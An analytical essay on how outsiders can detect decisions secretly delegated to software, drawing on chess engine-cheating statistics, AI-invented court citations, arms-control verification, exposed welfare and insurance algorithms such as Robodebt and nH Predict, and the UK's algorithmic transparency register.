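Caseworkers often treat similar cases differently, while a fixed program gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same. Unusual consistency between offices may suggest that software made the decisions. But agencies also use checklists, training and standard letters to make their staff consistent, and a language model can word the same refusal differently every time. The written reasons for a decision may also have a recognisable AI style, which some conferences look for in peer reviews, though careful editing can remove it.

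A switch to software may also cause a sudden change in the approval rate. If an agency decides 1,000 cases a month and approves 60%, chance typically moves the monthly rate by about 1.5 percentage points, so a fall to 50% would stand out. With 50 cases a month, chance moves the rate by about 7 points, and the same fall might be due to chance. But a new law, a new manager or a recession can also change the rate suddenly, and software trained to reproduce the agency's past decisions might not change it at all.

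### Comparing chess moves with an engine's

Chess is close to the best case for detecting a machine from its decisions. The rules forbid players during a game to consult an engine, which is a program that calculates the best moves. Engines play far better than any person, and anyone can run one. Every move is on record, and a rating summarises how well each player usually plays.

In 2006, world chess championship finalist Veselin Topalov claimed that his opponent, Vladimir Kramnik, was consulting a program during trips to the bathroom. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Ken Regan ’81*, no statistical method existed for checking such a claim. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and strong chess player, set out to develop one.

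*Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* (Regan, 2024) describes a statistical test for engine use in chess. An engine assigns a value to each legal move, and a model uses these values and the player's rating to estimate how likely a player with that rating is to choose each move. Adding up the probabilities of the engine's highest-valued moves across positions gives the expected number of matches with the engine. The z-score is the gap between the actual and expected numbers, measured in standard deviations.

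Honest chess players often choose the same move as the engine. In *Prof. Regan's statistical system* (2025), Regan expects a player rated 2100, a strong amateur, to match the engine on about 50 moves in 100. The expected number rises only from 39 at a rating of 1400 to 61 at 2800, which is about world champion level. If an honest player has a 55% chance of matching the engine on each of 200 moves, he should match it about 110 times, with a standard deviation of about 7. Matching it 135 times would give him a z-score of about 3.55, which he would reach by luck in roughly one of every 5,000 sets of 200 moves.

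Some chess positions leave only one sensible move, so matching an engine's choice there is weak evidence that the player used one. ChessBase describes an early accusation in which Regan confirmed that the player's moves had often matched the engine's, but found that many of them were more or less forced. Without those moves, the match rate was normal. Officials therefore check for cheating in two stages. A quick screening compares each player with broad averages for their rating, and a full test, which takes hours per game, examines the particular positions. Most often, the full test finds that the positions were more clear-cut than usual, which lowers the suspicious score.

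A score's strength as evidence also depends on how common cheating is. Regan estimates that between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 players cheat in person, compared with between 1 in 50 and 1 in 200 online. Among 5,000 in-person players, about one cheats and about one honest player scores 3.55 or higher by luck. If every cheat also scores that high, a player with such a score is as likely to be innocent as guilty. Among 5,000 online players, up to 100 cheat, so under the same assumption a player with that score is up to 100 times as likely to be guilty as innocent.

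High scores also turn up by chance because so many people play. Regan counts almost 100,000 individual results a year in the prize events of the International Chess Federation (FIDE), so about 20 honest players a year should reach a z-score of 3.55. In 2023, his screening gave a score equivalent to a z of 5 to a player rated in the 1400s who had won only 4 points out of 9. FIDE accepts a z-score of 2.5 if there is other evidence of cheating, but would consider judging a case on statistics alone only at about 5. An honest player reaches 5 about once in 3.5 million results.

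This standard protects honest players, but it also protects those who cheat only occasionally. If the player in the example takes the engine's move twice in a game of 40 moves, he adds only about 0.9 matches on average, because he would probably have found one of the two moves himself. Luck alone typically moves the total in a game by about 3. He would have to play about 300 games before his expected z-score reached 5. If he used the engine only for moves he would never have found, he would still need about 60 games.

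More sophisticated statistics help only somewhat. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, simulated games and tested a method that considers both the number and the timing of good moves. It caught heavy engine use over many games, but almost always missed a cheat who took only a handful of engine moves per game. Even two assisted moves a game can help a player substantially. In the engine simulations of *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026), they raised the average score to about 0.71, where 1 is a win and 0.5 a draw.

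People may gain less from engine help than a simulated player does. In *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals*, Pinhata describes a tournament in which the grandmaster and economist David Smerdon gave some players engine suggestions at critical moments. Those players did worse than usual on their other moves, apparently because they felt distracted and guilty.

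Opponents are poor detectors too. In Smerdon's tournament, 69% of accusations were correct. In a separate test, more than 4,000 people judged seven games each and were right about 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The best predictor of an accusation in the tournament was how many blunders the accuser had made, and the number of engine moves made no difference. People who have just lost a benefit may be equally quick to suspect a machine. FIDE's rules make reckless or manifestly unfounded accusations an offence. A decision by FIDE (2026) deals with complaints on this and other grounds against Kramnik, whom Topalov had accused twenty years earlier.

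Online platforms act on less evidence than a tribunal would need. In its *Fair Play Policy*, Chess.com reserves the right to change an account's status at its "sole discretion". In June 2026, it closed 148,623 accounts for fair-play violations, 18 of them belonging to titled players, according to *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026). *Fair Play Update* (2026) gives 152,000 closures for January, or 0.52% of active users. These figures don't show how many people cheat, because they leave out everyone the company missed, and one person can open several accounts. *Breaking Down 100,000 Closures a Month* reports that nearly 40% of closed accounts are at most two weeks old.

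Chess.com reviewed about 28,000 appeals in the first quarter of 2025 and granted 0.2% of them, or about 56, according to *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*. The low rate may reflect very accurate detection, but an innocent player would also struggle to prove from the moves alone that no engine had chosen them.

Supervision helps because it makes cheating harder and produces evidence other than the moves. In a tournament hall, arbiters can watch the players and spectators, and a phone found in someone's pocket can turn an inconclusive z-score into a strong case. In September 2025, Chess.com made supervision software called Proctor mandatory in online events with prizes. Its *Fair Play Update* (2025) for November reports significantly fewer cases of cheating in those events since. Of the 16 titled players it banned that month, all but a couple had broken the rules in ordinary games rather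 than prize events. The company can count only the cases it detects, but supervision should make detection easier, so the drop probably means that fewer people cheated.

Machine decisions are harder to detect in a welfare agency than in chess. The agency's case files are confidential, its software may belong to a private company, and no rating shows how well a caseworker decides without help. A chess engine stands out partly because it plays better than people, but an agency may want software that decides just as its staff would. Chess rules also forbid all help, so any sign of an engine is a sign of a breach. Most norms against AI delegation permit advice, so signs that someone used AI would not prove a breach.

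### Invented citations in court

Language models sometimes cite court cases that don't exist. People rarely do this, so an invented case is strong evidence that a model helped to write the document. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It contained 129 cases around May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* (2025), and about 712 by the end of that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company blog.

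Most entries concern lawyers or people representing themselves, but some concern the people who decide cases. In 2025, errors of this kind exposed the use of AI in the chambers of two American federal judges. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. The following month, Georgia's Supreme Court threw out a trial court's order in a case for which Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge under AI use.

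This kind of evidence produces few false alarms, but it exposes only careless people. As Willison (2025) notes, the database covers lawyers who were caught, a much smaller group than those who used AI. Anyone can look up a citation before filing a document, and Charlotin has built a program that checks references automatically. A judge could let a model decide a case, run the ruling through such a checker and correct the false citations, and nothing in the ruling would show that she had delegated the decision. An invented citation doesn't prove delegation either, because a careless judge may have reached her own conclusion and then asked a model for supporting cases.

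Invented citations may also become rarer as models improve. Suppose a model invents a case in 20% of the rulings it writes, judges overlook half of these errors, and somebody later notices half of the errors the judges overlooked. Then 5% of delegated rulings are exposed. If a better model invents a case in only 2% of rulings and the other rates stay the same, 0.5% are exposed.

The database's growth doesn't contradict this, because the count also rises when more people use models or more readers check citations. But the problem may not disappear soon. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools, even though these tools retrieve real documents before they answer.

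### When permitted and forbidden uses look alike

States that want to limit weapons also have to tell forbidden activities from permitted ones. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit their battleships without requiring inspections. No merchant ship has a battleship's guns and armour, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that spies could reliably count the battleships a country was building. But the United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and negotiators found no acceptable way to verify which purpose a spacecraft was for.

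Such a distinction can become clearer over time. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and the Soviet Union rejected the inspections the Americans wanted as part of a missile freeze. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in underground silos, while the space rockets took off from well-known sites above ground. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

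As with the spacecraft, software that advises and decides through the same interface looks the same in either use. A doctor who weighs its recommendation and one who just obeys it both click "accept", and the login, the licence and the letter are identical. The difference is whether the doctor examined the case, which happens away from the software. A hospital could buy separate tools for advising and deciding, much as the silos separated missiles from space rockets, but a doctor in a hurry could still treat the advisory tool's answer as final.

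Inspectors can find out things that outsiders can't, but an organisation may refuse to admit them even if it has done nothing wrong. Coe and Vaynman explain this with a model of two states, one of which might secretly arm while the other monitors it. The monitoring state must have a good enough chance of detecting a breach, but it must not learn so much about the other state's weaknesses that it would rather exploit them than keep the agreement. If the monitoring needed to deter cheating would reveal too much, no agreement is possible, although both states would be better off with one. If monitoring revealed only breaches, the states could always find an agreement, and it would never require perfect monitoring.

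Coe and Vaynman's starkest example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. It kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what they revealed to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never convinced the world that the programmes were over, which contributed to the war of 2003.

An insurer might similarly refuse to open its records because they contain patients' files and the claims-payment criteria its rivals would like to see. The logs of a general-purpose chatbot may reveal even more, since employees also use it for business plans, personnel matters and private questions. Refusing an inspection is therefore weak evidence of delegation. But regulators are in a better position than the states in the model, because they can often compel an insurer to cooperate and the law can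 bind their inspectors to secrecy. Transparency and security are much harder to reconcile when competitors have to monitor one another.

### Estimating a share and proving a case

With a large enough set of decisions, an observer can estimate what share software made without any inspection. Suppose a welfare agency issues 10,000 refusals in cases where the applicant sent in a document late. Software overlooks the document in 30% of such cases, and caseworkers overlook it in 10%. If the document was overlooked in 16% of the refusals, software settled about 30% of them, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

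The same evidence gives a fairly precise estimate for the agency as a whole but leaves each individual case in doubt. The chance that software decided an applicant's case is about 56% if the agency overlooked her document and 25% if the agency considered it.

The estimate for the agency could also be wrong. If caseworkers actually overlook 13% of late documents, software settled only about 18% of the cases, and collecting more letters wouldn't correct the mistake. An observer could estimate the caseworkers' rate from the years before the agency had the software, but only if the staff and the kinds of cases have stayed much the same.

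A regulator could reasonably use such an estimate to open an investigation, because all the letters come from one agency, but could not fairly use it to discipline a particular caseworker. Even a long series of decisions by one person may not show whether that person used AI. Time reports that the organisers of a St. Louis tournament asked Regan to analyse grandmaster Hans Niemann's recent play. He found it within the expected range for Niemann's rating but did not claim that this exonerated Niemann.

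To prove that software decided her own case, the applicant would need evidence from outside the letter, such as a log showing that nobody had opened her file or a caseworker willing to say so.

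## How hidden automated decisions came to light in welfare, insurance and government

Between 2015 and 2026, outsiders learned of several large systems that had made decisions, or helped make them, without the knowledge of the people affected. Some came to light because employees talked to journalists, others because lawyers obtained the records or because thousands of people realised they had received the same strange letter. Most of these systems used fixed rules or older statistical models, not language models, but outsiders had the same trouble seeing how they were used.

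### Software that found debts and fraud

Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency, adjusts benefits to what a recipient earns each fortnight. Under a scheme known as Robodebt, it took a person's annual earnings from the tax office, spread them evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and honestly claimed benefits in the other half, when she had no work. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. Centrelink demanded repayment unless recipients could disprove such apparent income, sometimes with payslips several years old.

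Centrelink told recipients that their reported income differed from the tax office's figures and asked them to confirm or correct their income online. It did not clearly explain the income averaging. After a pilot in 2015, the scheme grew in 2016 from roughly 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 a week. By December 2016, recipients were comparing letters on social media and journalists were reporting their stories. Centrelink staff soon began helping the journalists.

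The public therefore knew about the averaging within about a year and a half, but the government kept using it for almost three more years. Early in 2017, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals held that averaging did not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish such decisions and the government did not appeal, so few people heard of the ruling. The government stopped averaging only in November 2019, days before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. A judge later said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

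A Royal Commission reported on Robodebt in July 2023 and called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that income averaging would be unlawful unless Parliament changed the law. People who could have stopped the scheme therefore had this warning before the pilot began.

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS, which compared claimants' records with their employers' and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. It sent claimants a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. Anyone who failed to reply within ten days could receive a finding of fraud without any employee reviewing the case. The state then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times that amount, and could collect the total from wages and tax refunds.

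Lawyers who represented the unemployed noticed the pattern, and a group of them sued in federal court in April 2015. The agency stopped issuing purely automated findings later that year. It reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 93% were wrong. It also reviewed about 31,000 findings that employees had played some part in, and about 44% of those were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but the 44% error rate suggests that many employees did not look closely at the cases. In 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a separate suit.

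In both countries, people could tell that something was wrong because they knew what they had earned. When an insurer refuses someone on medical grounds, that person usually can't be as sure, and may assume that a doctor knew better.

### Risk scores in the Netherlands

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications, but the system did not show them the reasons for a score. For part of that time, a non-Dutch nationality raised the score. Parents who had made small mistakes, or none, had to repay whole years of benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, and nobody told them that a score might have prompted the check.

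The model was only part of what became the childcare benefits scandal. The enormous debts came from a harsh reading of the law, and a team of officials chose many of the families without the model. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer in Eindhoven, noticed in 2014 that many parents at the same childminding agency were losing their benefits at once. The National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority in 2017, and from 2018 reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, together with members of parliament, uncovered a series of documents. In July 2020 the data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. The government resigned in January 2021, and the Netherlands later opened a public register of algorithms.

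Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, had written in 2017 that it had treated a group of these parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her memo became public only in 2020. As with Robodebt, an insider had reported the problem to people who could have acted but did not.

A public law authorised a second Dutch system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), from 2014, so its existence was never secret. It combined tax, benefits, housing and other records to flag residents of chosen neighbourhoods for possible fraud, but the authorities did not have to tell people that it had flagged them. Civil rights groups used information requests to find out where it was in use, then sued together with a trade union federation.

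The Dutch state refused to disclose SyRI's risk model, arguing that people could then adapt their behaviour to avoid being flagged. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. The state did not appeal, so the lawsuit ended SyRI even though the plaintiffs never learned how it chose people.

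### How reporters found nH Predict

In November 2022, someone who runs nursing homes complained to Bob Herman, a reporter at the medical news outlet STAT, that insurers were refusing to pay. According to An Arm and a Leg's *Son of Medicare* (2024), the source mentioned in passing that the insurers attributed everything to an algorithm. Goldsmith Awards' *Denied by AI* describes the source as an employee at a small nursing home. Either way, the source worked outside the insurer and dealt with many patients, and so could see a pattern that a single family would miss.

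nH Predict is an algorithm owned by naviHealth, a company that manages care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private insurance plans that the American government funds for older and disabled people. When a patient leaves hospital for a nursing home, nH Predict compares her diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million earlier patients. It estimates how long she will need to stay, down to a fraction of a day. naviHealth began managing care for the Medicare Advantage plans of UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, in July 2019, and UnitedHealth bought the company in May 2020.

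The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* reprints the articles that Herman and his colleague Casey Ross published in 2023. The first, on 13 March, described Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder whose insurer was another naviHealth customer. The algorithm estimated that she could leave in 16.6 days, and the insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. According to her medical notes, she could not yet dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later, after she had spent her life savings, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and concluded that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of treatment.

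Employees came forward as STAT's series went on. Some said that after UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, managers questioned staff who tried to extend a stay past the predicted date. In internal messages from 2021, staff complained that payment was ending for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor answered complaints about one physician by writing that he "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". naviHealth said it was not aware of these complaints and that it trains its physicians to read every document. According to *Denied by AI* (Online Journalism Awards), sources also showed the reporters the algorithm working on real patients, with names hidden.

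### The 1% target

On 14 November 2023, STAT reported on internal documents that set targets for naviHealth's case managers, who follow patients through their nursing home stays. In 2022, the managers were to keep the days their patients spent in nursing homes within 3% of the algorithm's estimate. For 2023, the limit was less than 1%.

The target applies to a case manager's patients as a group. If the algorithm allots ten patients 100 days in total, they may use no more than 101. If one of them develops pneumonia and needs five extra days, the other nine have to leave a total of four days early, or the case manager misses the target.

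Former case managers said they could be disciplined for missing the target, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her for missing her goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. According to a training document, if a nurse argued that a patient could not safely leave, staff were to explain that the algorithm had compared the patient with similar ones and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?"

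UnitedHealth said it neither uses the tool to deny care nor rewards employees for doing so. It said that medical directors, who are physicians, make every decision to refuse coverage and base each one on Medicare's criteria. According to naviHealth, the 1% target is based on company-wide data, is one of several performance measures and does not apply to an individual patient's care.

The documents are good evidence that the target existed, which the company did not deny, but they do not prove that the algorithm decided any particular case. Proving that would require knowing whether the company would have kept paying if nH Predict had predicted 30 days for the same patient instead of 17. A manager under pressure to meet the target would then have had a reason to let her stay, but a physician who really examined the file might have refused payment anyway.

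Accounts also differ on what patients knew. Under the training material, case managers were to discuss the predicted date with patients and their nursing homes twice before payment ended, so many families probably heard a date. Gloria Bent, whose husband was recovering from brain surgery, said naviHealth gave her one by telephone without mentioning an algorithm. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents patients in Wisconsin, said she often found the algorithm's report only after filing a legal complaint. naviHealth said it routinely shares the findings, if not the report itself.

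### The lawsuit and what it has established

On the day of STAT's third article, the family of Gene Lokken sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, the complaint alleges that the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation before the algorithm determined that his rehabilitation was finished. His family then paid for almost a year of care. Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar suit.

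The court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It let the contract claims go ahead because UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. This promise is a written norm against delegating decisions to AI. Members paid for plans that included it, but they could not tell from a refusal whether the company had kept it.

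UnitedHealth first tried to narrow the search for evidence. It proposed starting with the single question of whether it had used nH Predict instead of physicians to refuse care to the named plaintiffs. The court declined. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins required the company to produce, among other things:

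- documents that analyse or discuss nH Predict, including whether its makers designed it to supplant physicians' decisions;
- performance reviews and pay records of the staff who make recommendations about care;
- projected savings connected with the purchase of naviHealth;
- records of its internal AI review board and of government investigations into its use of AI for these claims.

Most of the documents UnitedHealth must hand over go back to 2017, so that the plaintiffs can compare practice before and after the tool arrived. According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, the company also had to identify the staff involved in refusing coverage to 300 members of the proposed class. It did not have to disclose the source code, but this probably matters little to the plaintiffs, because code shows how the tool makes a prediction, not whether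 a physician felt free to ignore it. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* notes that the material will not be publicly available, so the public may see little of the evidence.

The order does not find that the algorithm decided anything, a question Elkins left for later in the case. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account, in which about 2,000 care coordinators may approve coverage but not refuse it. If they can't establish that a stay is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who reviews it individually. If the company works this way in practice, nobody breached the norm. But a coordinator can affect the result by choosing which cases to refer, and a description of the procedure can't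 show how carefully a director reviews them.

The latest rulings concern procedure. UnitedHealth wanted to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved. Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) objected that the request came too late. The plaintiffs claim that members would have paid less for their insurance had they known about nH Predict, and they wanted time to find out what UnitedHealth had told its regulators. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that on 1 September Elkins allowed the new defence and gave the plaintiffs' experts until 14 October. Three days after that ruling, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) again denied every allegation it did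 not expressly admit.

*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set December 2027 as the date by which the case should be ready for trial, though the September hearing may change the schedule again. Even if it does not, a jury could not consider whether nH Predict replaced physicians until more than eight years after UnitedHealth began using it.

### What the refusal rates add

In October 2024, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report based on records from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% of requests in 2020 to 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Elkins cited this increase when she ordered the company to produce its older records.

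The increase fits the plaintiffs' account but doesn't prove it. naviHealth brought new staff, training and targets along with the algorithm, and any of these could have raised refusals. Insurers also relaxed some approval rules early in the pandemic, which may have made the 2020 rate unusually low. And these figures cover requests to approve care, whereas the suit mostly concerns when payment for a stay should end.

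The same limit applies to *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) on requests for admission to nursing homes in June 2024. The contractor naviHealth refused 14% of the requests it handled, while insurers refused 11% of those they decided themselves and other contractors refused 9%. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed, but across all the insurers, patients appealed only 18% of refusals. If naviHealth's patients appealed at that rate, then of every 1,000 requests, naviHealth refused 140, patients appealed about 25 of those refusals, and insurers reversed about 24, leaving about 115 refusals that no one reviewed.

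Widely shared posts about the lawsuit claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered traces the figure to the complaint, where it is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. The error rate among all refusals is probably lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. A reversal also doesn't show who or what made the first decision, and the inspector general's summary doesn't mention the algorithm.

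ProPublica's article on Cigna's PXDX system appeared twelve days after STAT's first article and drew on former medical directors and internal records. Lawsuits followed within months. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that patients asked a federal court in California on 30 October 2026 to let them sue on behalf of three million people. As with nH Predict, these are allegations, not findings against the company.

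### A chatbot and the humanities grants

In April 2025, the US National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds scholars, museums and archives, cancelled more than 1,400 grants. It told recipients that it was redirecting money to fit the president's agenda. Scholarly societies and writers sued. In March 2026, *The New York Times* reported evidence from the case showing that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had put short descriptions of the grants into ChatGPT. They asked whether each grant related to diversity, equity and inclusion, and limited the answer to 120 characters.

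This doesn't establish how many grants were lost because of ChatGPT's answer, since officials could have overruled it or might have cancelled the same grants without it. But a scholar who received the letter could not have guessed that anyone had consulted a chatbot. She found out because the plaintiffs were already suing over the cancellations and could question the staff under oath.

### How long it took

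The table counts from the start of each system to the first time the public could learn roughly how it worked.

| System | Start | Exposure | Delay | Main channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | 2015 (pilot) | December 2016 | About 1½ years | Recipients and journalists, then insiders |
| Childcare benefit risk model, Netherlands | 2013 | By July 2020 | Up to 7 years | Journalists, then an official investigation |
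| SyRI, Netherlands | 2014 | February 2020, in part | 6 years | Information requests and a lawsuit |
| MiDAS, Michigan | October 2013 | April 2015 | 1½ years | Claimants' lawyers and a lawsuit |
| PXDX, Cigna | Before 2013 | March 2023 | Over 10 years | Insiders and a journalist |
| nH Predict, UnitedHealth | July 2019 | March 2023 | 3 years 8 months | Nursing-home tip and journalists, then insiders |
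| ChatGPT, humanities grants | Spring 2025 | March 2026 | About 1 year | Lawsuit |

Several of these dates are debatable. naviHealth was managing the care of more than two million people for other insurers by 2015, and counting from then would double the delay for nH Predict. SyRI's existence was public from the start, but its risk model never became fully public.

Among the systems that ran for years, the two that wrongly demanded money from people came to light fastest, and Cigna's PXDX took longest. Many of PXDX's refusals were for small bills, and Cigna expected few patients to appeal. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that people investigate a large debt they know to be false sooner than a refused blood test.

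Nobody can calculate the chance of detection from this table, because it leaves out every system that is still hidden. Suppose 100 hidden systems start in the same year, and each year outsiders discover a tenth of those still hidden. After ten years, they will have found 65, with an average delay of about 4.6 years. The average for all 100, including the 35 not yet found, would be 10 years. If outsiders could never discover some of the systems, the known delays would be even more misleading.

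The exposed cases also differ in kind from the hidden ones. Claimants, lawyers and reporters found the automation while investigating harm. If a benefits agency's software decided as accurately as its caseworkers, it would lead to few complaints and no lawsuits, even if the agency had promised that a person would decide every case. These scandals are therefore good evidence that automated decisions can do great damage unseen, but little evidence of how often organisations break a norm against delegation without doing obvious damage.

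### When the witnesses lose their jobs

Employees supplied the main evidence against PXDX and much of the evidence about nH Predict. They knew things that no patient could, such as how fast doctors signed refusals or what managers said about the 1% target. If software takes over their jobs, an organisation may lose the people most likely to reveal how it decides.

STAT's articles of July and November 2023 drew on only five and three former naviHealth employees, respectively, some of whom may be the same people. The company now has about 2,300 clinicians. If each employee had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of giving a reporter evidence, the chance that at least one would do so in a year would be about 90% with 2,300 employees and about 2% with 20 engineers and managers. Employees don't decide independently, since one who speaks may encourage others, but a much smaller staff still means far fewer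 potential sources.

The people who remain may also know less. naviHealth's case managers met patients, read their notes and saw that the predicted date was wrong for some of them. Lynch objected to the target because she was a therapist who had to tell a nursing home that a 78-year-old should go down his stairs sitting. An engineer who maintains the software may see only that it is running normally.

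Michigan is the closest thing to a test of whether outsiders can expose an automated system without an insider's help. Its unemployment agency reportedly cut about a third of its staff around the time it introduced MiDAS, and outsiders still exposed the system within two years. Its fraud findings were wrong so often, and the penalties were so severe, that lawyers could see the pattern from outside. A more accurate system, or one that denied people only small sums, might have run for much longer.

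Layoffs can also create witnesses, because former employees have less to fear from their employer. Confidentiality agreements and the need for references still keep many of them quiet. Those who do speak can describe only what happened before they left, so five years later, nobody outside the organisation may know how the current system works.

Even a human reviewer who only clicks "approve" has some value as a potential witness. The Cigna doctors who signed refusals without reading them did little to protect patients, but they could later describe the practice. An organisation that automates the click as well saves the reviewers' salaries and leaves no reviewer who could testify. Reviewers do have a reason to stay silent, however, because exposing the practice means admitting that they took part in it.

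Written records can replace some of this testimony. The questions officials asked ChatGPT about humanities grants survived, as did naviHealth's targets. But an employee can approach a reporter unprompted, whereas somebody has to know enough to request a record before the organisation deletes it.

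## Registers and duties to disclose automated decisions

People can't request the records of a system they have never heard of, so several governments have required organisations to disclose automated decisions before anyone asks. They may have to list their systems in a public register, tell the people affected or open their records to an auditor.

A register would have shown the public that Cigna used PXDX, its claims software. A notice would have shown Nick van Terheyden that software had flagged his vitamin D test. An auditor could have asked for the spreadsheet of sign-off times. The table compares these duties on the four questions about observability.

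| Question | Public register | Notice to the person affected | Auditor's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a breach occur? | Unknown, but a system is in use | Unknown, but software played a part | Often answerable from logs and sign-off times |
| Who committed it? | Names the organisation | Names the organisation | May also identify departments or individuals |
| Who can see? | Everyone | One person | The auditor and whoever gets the report |
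| Can they respond? | Mostly through publicity | By appealing or complaining | Only if the auditor or a regulator can impose penalties |

### The British register

The UK government introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. The standard provides a template for describing an algorithmic tool, and a public website collects the completed records. It was voluntary until February 2024, when it became mandatory for central government.

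The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers ministries, other departments and the public bodies that serve or regularly deal with the public. They must publish a record for every tool, in use or on trial, that interacts directly with the public or has a "significant influence" on decisions affecting people. Scoring or sorting cases can count as significant influence even if an official makes the final decision, so a department can't avoid the duty just by having an official approve the result. But because tools that only advise also need a record, a record doesn't show that anyone has delegated a decision.

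The exemptions follow the Freedom of Information Act. The department leaves out whatever it could lawfully withhold if someone requested the complete record under that Act, such as a commercial secret or a detail that would help people cheat a fraud check. Usually it should publish a vaguer record, but if it would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, it publishes nothing.

The policy also excludes ad hoc uses of language models, such as a civil servant using Microsoft Copilot to summarise a meeting. If she asked Copilot whether to grant someone's application, that would influence a decision, but her department couldn't register that use without knowing about it.

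As Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom* explains, a record has two tiers. The first briefly describes what the tool does and why the department uses it. The second covers technical details, data, risks and procurement. The template also asks how people review the tool's output, the most relevant question here, but the department describes its own review. If it writes that a caseworker reviews every recommendation, that could mean the caseworker spends an hour reading or just clicks to approve.

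Records were slow to appear. According to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), the website had 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous twelve months, so only six had appeared in the standard's first two and a half years. An official told the Open Government Partnership that teams did not immediately send in records even after ministers had agreed to the mandate. Departments first had to find out which tools they had.

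By April 2026 there were 125 records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website. The Government Digital Service reported that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified as of March that year. It called this a "full picture" of central government services, which seems too strong because the claim leaves out public bodies attached to departments, tools introduced after March, and tools that departments had overlooked or kept quiet about. English councils, which make many decisions about housing and social care, don't have to publish records.

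The policy specifies no penalty for a department that fails to publish. Journalists or members of Parliament might question the department, but only if they knew that a record was missing.

### How much other registers leave out

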